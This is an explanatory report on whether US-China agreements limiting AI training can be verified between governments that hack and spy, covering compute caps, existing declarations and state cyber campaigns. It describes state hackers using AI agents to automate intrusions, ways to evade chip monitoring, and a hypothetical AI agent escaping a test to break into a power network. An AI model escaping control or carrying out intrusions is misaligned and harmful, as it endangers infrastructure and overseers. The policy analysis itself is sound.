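# Can international agreements constrain AI development among states that hack and spy on each other?

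## What would an AI treaty limit, and why might hacking and surveillance defeat it?

An international agreement on AI development is a promise between governments to limit how they and the companies under their laws build or use AI. It is a treaty if it binds them under international law and a political commitment if it does not. Most proposals start with the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. In September 2026, those governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that neither step includes enforcement or verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement.

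A treaty with real limits would have to work between governments that practise state hacking (breaking into foreign computer systems to steal information or disrupt operations) and mass surveillance (collecting the communications or data of whole populations, not only of named suspects). How much these practices would weaken the treaty depends on what it limits.

### Training a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It is a neural network, a large web of simple processing units arranged in layers. What it can do depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, engineers feed the network enormous quantities of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*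 (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A second stage, post-training, refines the model with less computing and a great deal of human labour. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

At the end the developer has a file of weights. Anyone who copies that file can run the model without repeating the training.

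The chips sit in data centres, which need a lot of electricity and cooling. Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks 99 AI data centres with a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, including cooling. New York City's demand peaks at 11 gigawatts. The largest data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, draws 1,246 megawatts for its computers alone and holds the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip the industry uses as a standard measure of computing power. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

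Training compute is the total number of calculations that go into training a model. It is the product of four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × rated speed per chip × share of that speed achieved × time

An H100 chip can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. At a third of that speed, 100,000 of them would perform about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, which is Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4, the model xAI released in 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* equates twice that amount, 10²⁷ operations, with running an ordinary laptop for 30 million years. A quarter as many chips would take four times as long, or about a year, to reach Grok 4's total.

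### Why most proposals limit compute

A treaty could in principle restrict training data, algorithms, research or finished models, but most proposals restrict compute. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* made the now-standard argument for this in 2024. Compute is detectable, because nobody can acquire or use tens of thousands of advanced chips without being noticed. It is excludable, because chips are physical objects that governments can supply or withhold, and quantifiable, because officials can count chips and look up their speeds. Algorithms are much harder to control, because a researcher can memorize one and take it abroad, and two laboratories can discover the same one independently. The United Nations Scientific Advisory Board (2025) adds in a brief that frontier developers need compute and will probably rely on it more as systems gain wider abilities.

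Compute also suits a rule that must apply before a model is trained, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that a developer can estimate a training run's compute before starting it, and an outsider can check the figure afterwards. The supply chain for chips is also narrow, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden data centres.

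Compute remains a proxy for capability, which is what worries governments, but it has become a less reliable one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing while a model is in use. In an early example from Epoch AI, OpenAI's o1 far outperformed the company's GPT-4o on hard science and mathematics questions after a small amount of training in reasoning, whereas the same compute spent on more pre-training would have achieved almost nothing. That training would barely have counted toward a compute limit. A few proposals therefore go beyond compute, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how states might check compliance with limits on the research itself.

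### Four kinds of limit

Under the mildest proposal, each side would tell the other before starting a large training run and could then go ahead. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers this weaker than a cap on capability but still useful, since it makes surprise less harmful without holding either side back.

A cap forbids training runs that use more than a set amount of compute, called the compute threshold. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) considers limits on both single runs and the capacity of data centres. Negotiators can therefore write the threshold as a total number of operations or as operations per second (*How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). A fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated. OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took 90 to 100 days to train. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do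 more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 a single Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could do 23 runs of that size every month.

Bans on particular uses of AI do not restrict training. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, though neither side has explained how this will work. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* favours controls on dangerous uses because a freeze on development requires each party to give up an advantage today and trust that its rivals are doing the same. But uses can be hard to inspect. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, warns that detailed rules for mobile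 devices that run AI in sensitive fields such as weapons would face severe political obstacles.

A halt stops all advances in frontier capability. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would have each party promise that it "shall not develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that limits the scale of training and restricts dangerous research, but keeps current, safe applications available. Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sets dates for a halt. As Gan (2026) summarises it in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres during the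 pause. Gan observes that each country would still have an incentive to advance in secret. A rush of this kind, to gain a forbidden capability before the others can respond, is called a breakout.

### The reference case

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, uses a deliberately demanding reference case. The United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run that exceeds a set amount of computation on the chips covered by the agreement. The agreement would forbid undeclared runs above that threshold and allow declared ones under monitoring.

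Companies would do much of the work. National law in each country would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would receive narrow reports on chip use, compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring, and request access to a site if the evidence suggested a breach. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. These checks are called cooperative monitoring because they need the inspected state's consent.

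If the threshold were 10²⁶ operations, a laboratory would have to declare a training run the size of Grok 4's before starting it. Carrying out the run without declaring it would violate the treaty even if the resulting model were harmless.

Daley assumes that both governments would want such a bargain. They plausibly would if each expected development to continue and neither thought that a small lead would last. If a large enough lead could become permanent, the country in front would lose by giving warning and would have little reason to sign. Daley also simplifies by considering only two countries, since other states host relevant chips and cloud services. Still, the idea has some backing in the industry. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support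 tools for pacing AI development. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) have since examined how the two countries might check each other's commitments, and they conclude that practical arrangements need more research and testing.

### The objection from hacking and spying

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. In their view, American law would hold American companies to the terms, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies could ignore them. They point to a campaign that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool to carry out 80 to 90 percent of an espionage operation against about thirty targets. Roughly four of the intrusions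 succeeded. A few months before the disclosure, China's premier had proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI.

The article argues that inspectors could not help, because the same model can write a legal brief and draft a phishing campaign with no change that anyone could inspect. It says that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing the espionage case and this point about inspection. It puts the likelihood that any treaty will actually limit frontier work in autocracies at "essentially zero", and argues that Washington should deny its rivals chips and move as fast as it can.

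They direct the objection at China, but it is stronger when applied to both countries. American agencies also break into foreign networks and intercept communications on a large scale, so Chinese officials have reason to doubt that the United States would honor a treaty. This general objection contains four claims, each of which needs different evidence.

1. States that ignore rules online will ignore a treaty. This is an inference from conduct in one field to conduct in another. Dodge and Hochberg support it with older cases of bad faith, among them Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control. Present relations offer little comfort: Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report mistrust and accusations of AI theft around the talks of September 2026.

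2. They can cheat in secret. A government could hide a data centre underground or place it in a power plant to mask its electricity use, two evasions that Wasil and colleagues describe. It could also divide the work. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of, say, 5,000 chips might jointly carry out a large run, and twenty such sites would hold the hundred thousand chips of a run the size of Grok 4's. There are plenty of chips outside the best-known laboratories, whose combined share of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 was probably under half, on an estimate from Epoch AI. Skill at hacking helps directly here. If the monitoring relies on chips that report their own location, a state that extracts a chip's secret key can make it report a false one.

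3. They will use inspections to spy. A monitor who wants to confirm the size of a run may ask about chip inventories, network traffic and the workload itself, and from the answers, as Daley notes, could also learn how quickly the other state can mobilise its computing power. Information that proves compliance can expose military or commercial weaknesses, which is the transparency-security trade-off.

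4. They can steal what they promised not to build. A state that copies the weights of a rival's model obtains the model without any training run, so it would not breach the reference case at all. The declarations might even help the thief, since each one would alert the other side's intelligence service that a valuable file was about to exist. Nor is copying weights the only route. Dodge and Hochberg say that the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained its model on the outputs of Western ones, against the owners' prohibitions.

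Spying can also help a treaty work, because a government that spies well does not have to take its rival's word and may catch cheating that inspectors would miss. States have long checked compliance with arms agreements through national technical means, which are tools such as satellites and signals interception that they can use to watch others without consent. For AI, Wasil and colleagues suggest using customs and financial records, reports from insiders, infrared images that show heat from computing equipment, and electricity grid data obtained through espionage.

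Even without secret sources, analysts can learn a lot about a data centre. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks the growth of an AI data centre in Inner Mongolia using satellite images, company disclosures and a model of the site's cooling equipment. Its analysts judged when buildings had started operating partly from the blur of moving fans on the cooling towers and, in one case, from the cars parked outside. They estimated that in August 2026 the site had computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with 170 megawatts of power for the computers. At a third of its rated speed, a site of that size could match the training compute of Grok 4 in about three and a half months. The images do not show whether the site has been used for a training run that large, but an intercepted message might.

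## What have governments agreed about AI so far, and does any of it bind them?

No international agreement yet limits the training of AI models. Since 2023 governments have signed declarations about AI, set up a scientific panel and promised a warning channel, and one group has negotiated a treaty on AI and human rights. That treaty creates legal duties, but it excludes defence and lets each party exempt its intelligence agencies. The United States and China have made only political commitments to each other about AI.

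| Agreement | Legally binding? | Military and intelligence work | Checks on compliance | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-led declaration on military AI (2023) | No | Military use only | None | Nothing specified |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | No | Not mentioned | None | Nothing specified |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | Yes, for states that ratify it | Defence excluded; parties may exempt national security | Parties report on their own measures | Negotiation between the parties |
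| US-China statement on nuclear weapons (2024) | No | Covers the decision to use nuclear weapons | None | Nothing specified |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue (2025) | No duties on AI developers or states | Non-military AI only | Nothing to check | Nothing specified |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | No | Unclear | Each side reports its own incidents | Nothing specified |
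| US-China understanding on military decisions (November 2026) | No; only Washington describes it as agreed | Military decisions; intelligence not mentioned | None | Nothing specified |
| White House accord with AI companies (September 2026) | No | Commitments fall on companies | Outside auditors | No legal penalty |
| Manchester Compact (proposed for 2027) | Probably not | Not yet known | "Independent checks", undefined | Not yet known |

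### From Bletchley to the United Nations

At the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration, including the United States and China. They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to study the risks together, while leaving each country to make its own policy. This was a rare common statement by the two rivals, but it required neither to give anything up. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain declined.

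A year after Bletchley, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this statement in their published accounts of the meeting. The commitment is narrow because an AI system could still analyse radar data or recommend a response, as long as a person made the decision. Outsiders could not verify that a person decides, because they would need to see launch procedures that each state guards closely. Still, the promise has a fair chance of being kept, because no leader wants to lose control of their arsenal.

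The United States has also gathered support for a broader declaration on responsible military use of AI. States that endorse it pledge, among other things, to train the people who use such systems and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than fifty states, not including China, had endorsed it by the end of 2024.

The United Nations has focused on building shared knowledge about AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise research on AI's risks and benefits each year, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments discuss the findings. The panel's reports are meant to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the mandate covers only non-military uses. Neither body can bind states. Even so, the United States and Paraguay voted against the panel's members in February 2026, the only states to do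 so, while 117 voted in favour.

### What the security exemptions leave out

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day. The convention binds signatories only once they ratify it. Parties agree to ensure that public authorities use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, each party can apply the convention's rules or take other suitable measures.

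Article 3 excludes national defence from the convention altogether. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although the drafters added that such activities should still respect international law, including human rights law. The article also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

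The national security exemption matters most here because it covers the agencies that hack and spy. The main one in the United States is the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. If the NSA used an AI model to search foreign routers for weaknesses or to sort millions of intercepted calls, the United States could ratify the convention and still not have to account to the other parties for either project. National courts and the European Court of Human Rights can hear complaints about surveillance, but they do so under other laws and treaties. The European Union's AI Act similarly excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

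There is a reasonable case for such exemptions in a human rights treaty. Few governments would agree to document their intelligence methods for foreigners, and a convention that exempts intelligence work can still protect people from unfair software in hiring, policing or welfare.

The same exemption would defeat a treaty that limited training, because either government could escape the limit by calling a forbidden run a security project. A run the size of Grok 4's needs a hundred thousand chips whether it is for a bank or an intelligence service, and companies and agencies could pass the finished weights to each other. The exclusion for research would do as much damage, because training takes place before a system is released. A compute threshold would therefore have to cover the agencies that governments have so far kept out of binding rules on AI, and someone would have to check their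 data centres.

So far, states have accepted legal duties on AI only where their armed forces and intelligence agencies can be exempt. On military AI, they have made only non-binding political commitments. Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons began in 2014 and had produced no treaty by the end of 2025.

### September 2026: a dialogue and a channel

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the proposal did not touch American export controls on chips. Xi Jinping arrived in Washington for a state visit three days later. The White House announced the result in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the last night of the visit, and China's State Council published its own version the next day.

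*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both countries' texts, which are so alike that officials must have worked from a common draft. In each, the two countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agree to establish a channel for incidents. The differences are small. Washington wrote that the countries had "established" the dialogue and would hold the next exchange "by" November. Beijing wrote that they had agreed to establish it and would meet "in" November.

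They also used different names for the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence", or SI, as a name for all AI. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use it. But the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, and so does *Urgent* (2026), the announcement by China's state news agency, Xinhua. The name matters little, but the discrepancy shows that one government may announce an agreement that doesn't appear in the other's text. This happened again in November over something more serious.

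Bessent gave more details of the plans in a speech in New York on 10 November. The dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The two governments also intend to share good testing practices (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026). Each side would be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving its own models.

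Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what a notification would contain. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without a definition of an incident, neither government can accuse the other of failing to report one. Even with a definition, silence could mean either that nothing had gone wrong or that a government was hiding an incident.

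The September summit also dealt with ordinary military crises. China's Foreign Ministry said the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

### What was agreed in Shenzhen?

In October the US and Chinese governments were discussing whether their leaders' next meeting could produce cooperation on AI, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. It was their third meeting of the year, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

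The claim that they agreed something about military AI comes from Bessent, who spoke to the broadcaster CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him at length. He put the commitment in several ways, and they do not mean the same thing:

- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
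- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

Taken literally, the first version would forbid a ship's defences from firing automatically at an incoming missile, while the last would let software choose every target in a campaign as long as a general had ordered the campaign. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the term Biden and Xi used for nuclear weapons. Bessent did not mention espionage when describing the pledge, and none of his versions seems to cover the theft of a rival's model weights.

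Beijing's account is different. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. The account doesn't mention military decisions, and it attributes the remark about human control only to Xi. It does say that the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship, so the Chinese drafters used the word when they wanted to. Perhaps the leaders did reach an understanding on military decisions and Beijing chose not to publish it, but China has so far made no public commitment that anyone could hold it to. The 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons is better supported because both governments published it.

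Trump's description was vaguer than Bessent's. He said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). At the APEC meeting he had said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle the technology, though he granted that some of its harmful elements needed careful management. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the Chinese ministry's account of the bilateral meeting contains no specific safety mechanism. In July, by contrast, Xi had called for shared governance rules and technical standards.

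A government that objects to global rules could still make a bargain with one other country, which is what Daley's reference case describes. But a duty to declare large training runs would control AI development, and nothing Trump said in Shenzhen suggests he would accept that duty.

Trump and Xi met Vladimir Putin the same day, and the three leaders issued a declaration with four points, none of them about AI. In the last point, reproduced in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), they reaffirmed that a nuclear war "must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. This was an obvious place to repeat the 2024 commitment to human control, with Russia joining as a third party, but they did not. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

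Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He said the pledge on military decisions had nothing to do with competition. That is probably why the two countries could agree to it, since keeping a human involved in launching a war, unlike a compute threshold, does not slow down either country's laboratories.

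Domestic politics also favours non-binding promises. An American president needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. Trump's party had just lost control of Congress, and the leader of the Senate's Democrats called the three-way summit "a historic embarrassment". A political commitment needs no Senate vote, but the next president can abandon it without breaking international law.

### Promises by companies and a British proposal

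On 29 September, four days after Xi's visit ended, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

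The accord concerns work that a treaty would need, though it is not an agreement between states. In the reference case, the two governments rely on records that companies keep, and auditors who already know a laboratory's systems could help produce them. Chinese officials would have little reason to trust those records yet, because the companies choose and pay the auditors, and nothing comparable binds the companies' Chinese competitors.

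Britain wants a wider agreement. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) proposes a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Britain will seek the compact during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law.

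The G20 has the right members, including the United States, China and Russia, but its declarations are not legally binding. Because it works by consensus, Trump's objection to global regulation would be enough to keep strict terms out of the text. The value of the proposal's "independent checks" depends on who would do the checking and whether they could enter a government's data centre.

### Why a warning channel may still be worth having

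The September channel has value even though it limits nothing. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told the Associated Press that regular contact between officials could make stability more durable than the personal diplomacy of two leaders can.

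The model is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It did not reduce either country's nuclear arsenal. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the United States sent aircraft from a carrier towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leadership that the planes were there only to investigate. The ship was in danger because it was spying, and Johnson's truthful message helped to keep the Soviets from misreading the American response.

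An AI accident could create the same kind of confusion. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company's network, the Chinese engineers who found the intrusion might mistake it for an NSA operation. A quick warning would give Beijing another explanation to consider before it retaliated, and perhaps the technical details needed to stop the agent.

A government's record of hacking makes its warnings about AI accidents harder to believe. If it often breaks into foreign networks, it could falsely claim that an AI did so by accident, and the government receiving the warning would know this. The sender could make its account more believable by handing over logs and explaining how the model behaved, but foreign intelligence services would also want that information. Even a warning channel therefore involves some trade-off between transparency and security.

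Both governments nonetheless have a selfish reason to use the channel honestly at least some of the time, because neither gains from a conflict that starts with an accident. That remains true even if they keep spying on each other. A cap on training is harder to sustain, since each side might gain from breaking it. The channel could also help the governments introduce the mildest kind of limit, advance notice of large training runs, which would need named officials, agreed definitions and someone who responds when contacted.

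That last requirement can be hard to meet. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and Beijing refused. The two governments held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round before Biden left office.

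## How far do states disregard the law when they hack and spy?

State hacking almost always breaks the criminal law of the country it targets. It breaks international law less often, because states have never agreed to a general ban on spying and still dispute when an intrusion violates another country's sovereignty. But the United States, Britain, Russia and China have all broken rules they had accepted, mostly in secret.

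### The record from 2013 to 2025

The public evidence is lopsided. Most of the companies that investigate intrusions and publish their findings are based in the United States or allied countries, and they mainly expose foreign hackers. The best evidence about American and British operations comes from a leak.

In June 2013 journalists began publishing internal documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had copied. One was a secret court order requiring the phone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day, including who called whom and for how long. GCHQ, the NSA's British partner, had tapped more than 200 fibre-optic cables by 2012. In the Bahamas the NSA recorded nearly every mobile phone call and kept the audio for up to a month. It had also broken into the servers of the Chinese company Huawei, partly to learn how to spy through the equipment Huawei sold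 abroad.

Nobody seriously disputes who ran these programmes, because the leaked documents were the agencies' own and the US government soon acknowledged collecting the phone records. Three months before the leak, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, had told a Senate committee that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans.

Two years later the United States was the victim. Hackers copied background checks on 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps files on federal employees. The checks cover foreign contacts, debts and drug use. Clapper called China the leading suspect, while the Chinese government blamed criminals. The United States imposed no sanctions for the theft, and Clapper said American agencies would not have hesitated "for a minute" given the same chance.

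In the SolarWinds operation of 2020, hackers hid malicious code in an update to a network-management program that SolarWinds, a Texas company, supplied to businesses and governments. About 18,000 customers installed the update, and the hackers then explored the networks of roughly a hundred companies and nine US federal agencies. In April 2021 the American and British governments attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The United States expelled ten Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions. Russia denied involvement.

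Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against phone companies, began in 2019 and came to light only in 2024, according to Fortune (2025). The hackers intercepted more than a million call records and targeted the calls and texts of over 100 Americans, including Donald Trump. The Independent reports that they also gained access to court-authorised wiretap requests, from which Beijing could have learned whom American investigators were watching. The FBI warned at least 600 organisations that the hackers had shown interest in their systems, Defense One (2025) reported.

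In a joint advisory with unusually detailed attribution, the NSA (2025) and agencies in Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia and New Zealand named three Chinese companies that supply cyber services to China's army and Ministry of State Security. A spokesman for China's embassy in Washington replied that China opposes all cyberattacks.

The United States sanctioned one of the three companies in January 2025 but later shelved plans to sanction the ministry, to protect a trade truce, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Standard's *US halted plans to sanction Chinese spy agency to maintain trade truce*. American regulators also rolled back security rules for phone companies that they had introduced because of Salt Typhoon, according to Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025).

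Intelligence officials said the Salt Typhoon campaign went beyond accepted norms for spying, according to a Washington Post report in the Daily Herald. That is hard to reconcile with the NSA's actions in the Bahamas, where it had recorded the conversations of almost the entire population, although Salt Typhoon reached far more countries.

### Preparing for sabotage

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2024) and its partners concluded that Volt Typhoon, another Chinese group, was seeking footholds from which to disrupt critical infrastructure during a major crisis or conflict. The group had entered the networks of energy, water, transport and communications organisations. A water company has few secrets that would interest a foreign intelligence service, and the agencies called the group's choice of targets "not consistent with traditional cyber espionage" (quoted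 in SoS-VO, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*).

Exposure did not stop Volt Typhoon. After American authorities disrupted one of its networks of hijacked devices in early 2024, the group relied more on another, which researchers at the telecoms company Lumen call Silent Train. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) describes how the hackers route their traffic through a chain of compromised routers and other equipment, then dismantle it. They can build a new chain in under two minutes. Lumen has notified hundreds of victims.

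Beijing denies responsibility, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials at a private meeting in Geneva had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, and that the Americans present took this as a tacit admission.

The United States may do the same thing. In 2019 the New York Times reported that American forces had placed potentially crippling code in Russia's power grid, which Trump denied. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which keeps China's standard time. The ministry said the NSA had also tried to plant the means to disable a system that sends precise time signals. Power grids, banks and phone networks all rely on such signals.

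An earlier Chinese accusation included more technical detail. In 2022 a government cybersecurity centre and the company Qihoo 360 said that the NSA had used 41 hacking tools against Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research. They matched many of the tools to NSA software that had leaked in 2016 and 2017, and noted that the intruders worked American hours and took American holidays off. Western investigators also use such clues. But other hackers could use the tools once they had leaked, and the Chinese investigators did not publish enough data for outsiders to check their conclusions. The NSA generally neither confirms nor denies such claims. The accusation is plausible, given what the Snowden documents reveal about NSA operations against Huawei, but the public evidence for it is weaker than the evidence on Salt Typhoon.

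### Hacking with AI in 2026

AI agents now carry out many steps in some intrusions. A Chinese engineer released Artex, a tool that directs such agents, in the summer of 2026 as a defensive tool. It contains no model of its own, so users connect it to someone else's. Some attackers went from targeting a network to gaining privileged access in under three hours, according to an FBI alert that Greig describes in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (2026).

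In December American officials said that hackers tied to China had most likely used the AI tool Artex against systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department (Constantin, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*, 2026). The CIA shared the affected system with other spy agencies and used it to analyse public information. The system was unclassified (Inquisitr, *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI*, 2026), and the significance of the breaches remains unclear. Beijing routinely denies such allegations (AsiaOne, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, 2026).

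Copies of Artex circulate freely, so its presence on a network does not identify the attacker. Microsoft has said that Chinese state-aligned groups, including Salt Typhoon, use it, but criminals use it too.

Hackers working for other governments, or in their interest, also use AI. Anthropic disrupted a Russian-aligned spying campaign against more than 20 organisations, as Otto reports in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026). There is less public evidence about American operations, but US Cyber Command has hired at least one start-up, Twenty, to build AI tools for hacking. Twenty's chief executive, Joe Lin, says that attackers using Artex trade stealth and depth for speed.

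In July 2026, hackers targeted the kind of people who might advise on an AI treaty. They posed as a former White House science official and invited AI experts at universities, think tanks and law firms to join a fake policy committee. Those who replied received links to a page designed to steal their passwords. The security company Proofpoint linked the hackers to China, according to *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* (Greig, 2026).

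### Does international law forbid spying?

No general treaty forbids espionage in peacetime. *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study by nineteen legal experts convened by a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, concludes that cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, though the way a state carries it out may break international law. The manual is not legally binding, but it has influenced many governments.

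Lawyers disagree about what the lack of a treaty on spying means. Some hold that states may do whatever no rule prohibits. Others reply that agents who work secretly in another country violate its sovereignty, and that governments would not hide or deny their spying if they thought they had a right to it. But secrecy is weak evidence that governments think spying is illegal, since spies would need it even if their work were legal.

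Diplomats are the main exception. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961, which almost every state has joined, makes embassies, their archives and their official correspondence inviolable. The host government may not enter an embassy without permission or read its messages.

Governments break the rule that protects embassies and diplomatic correspondence. In the 1980s, Soviet agents planted listening devices in the walls of a new American embassy in Moscow. One of the Snowden documents listed 38 embassies and missions as NSA targets, and others described bugs in the European Union's offices in Washington. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* treats electronic correspondence as protected too. In 2023 hackers got into the official email of Nicholas Burns, the American ambassador in Beijing, and a US government review board judged that the hackers were affiliated with the Chinese state.

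Spying on treaty talks has also reached an international court. Timor-Leste accused Australia of having bugged its cabinet offices in 2004, while the two countries negotiated over undersea oil and gas. When Timor-Leste challenged the resulting treaty, Australian agents raided the office of one of its lawyers and took documents. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ordered Australia to keep the documents sealed and not to interfere with Timor-Leste's communications with its lawyers. Timor-Leste later dropped the case, so the court never ruled on whether the alleged bugging was lawful.

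### When does an intrusion violate sovereignty?

Sovereignty is a state's authority over its own territory. Under *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a cyber operation violates it by causing physical damage or disabling equipment in another country, or by interfering with work that only a government can do, such as running elections. The manual's experts could not agree whether lesser intrusions violate sovereignty.

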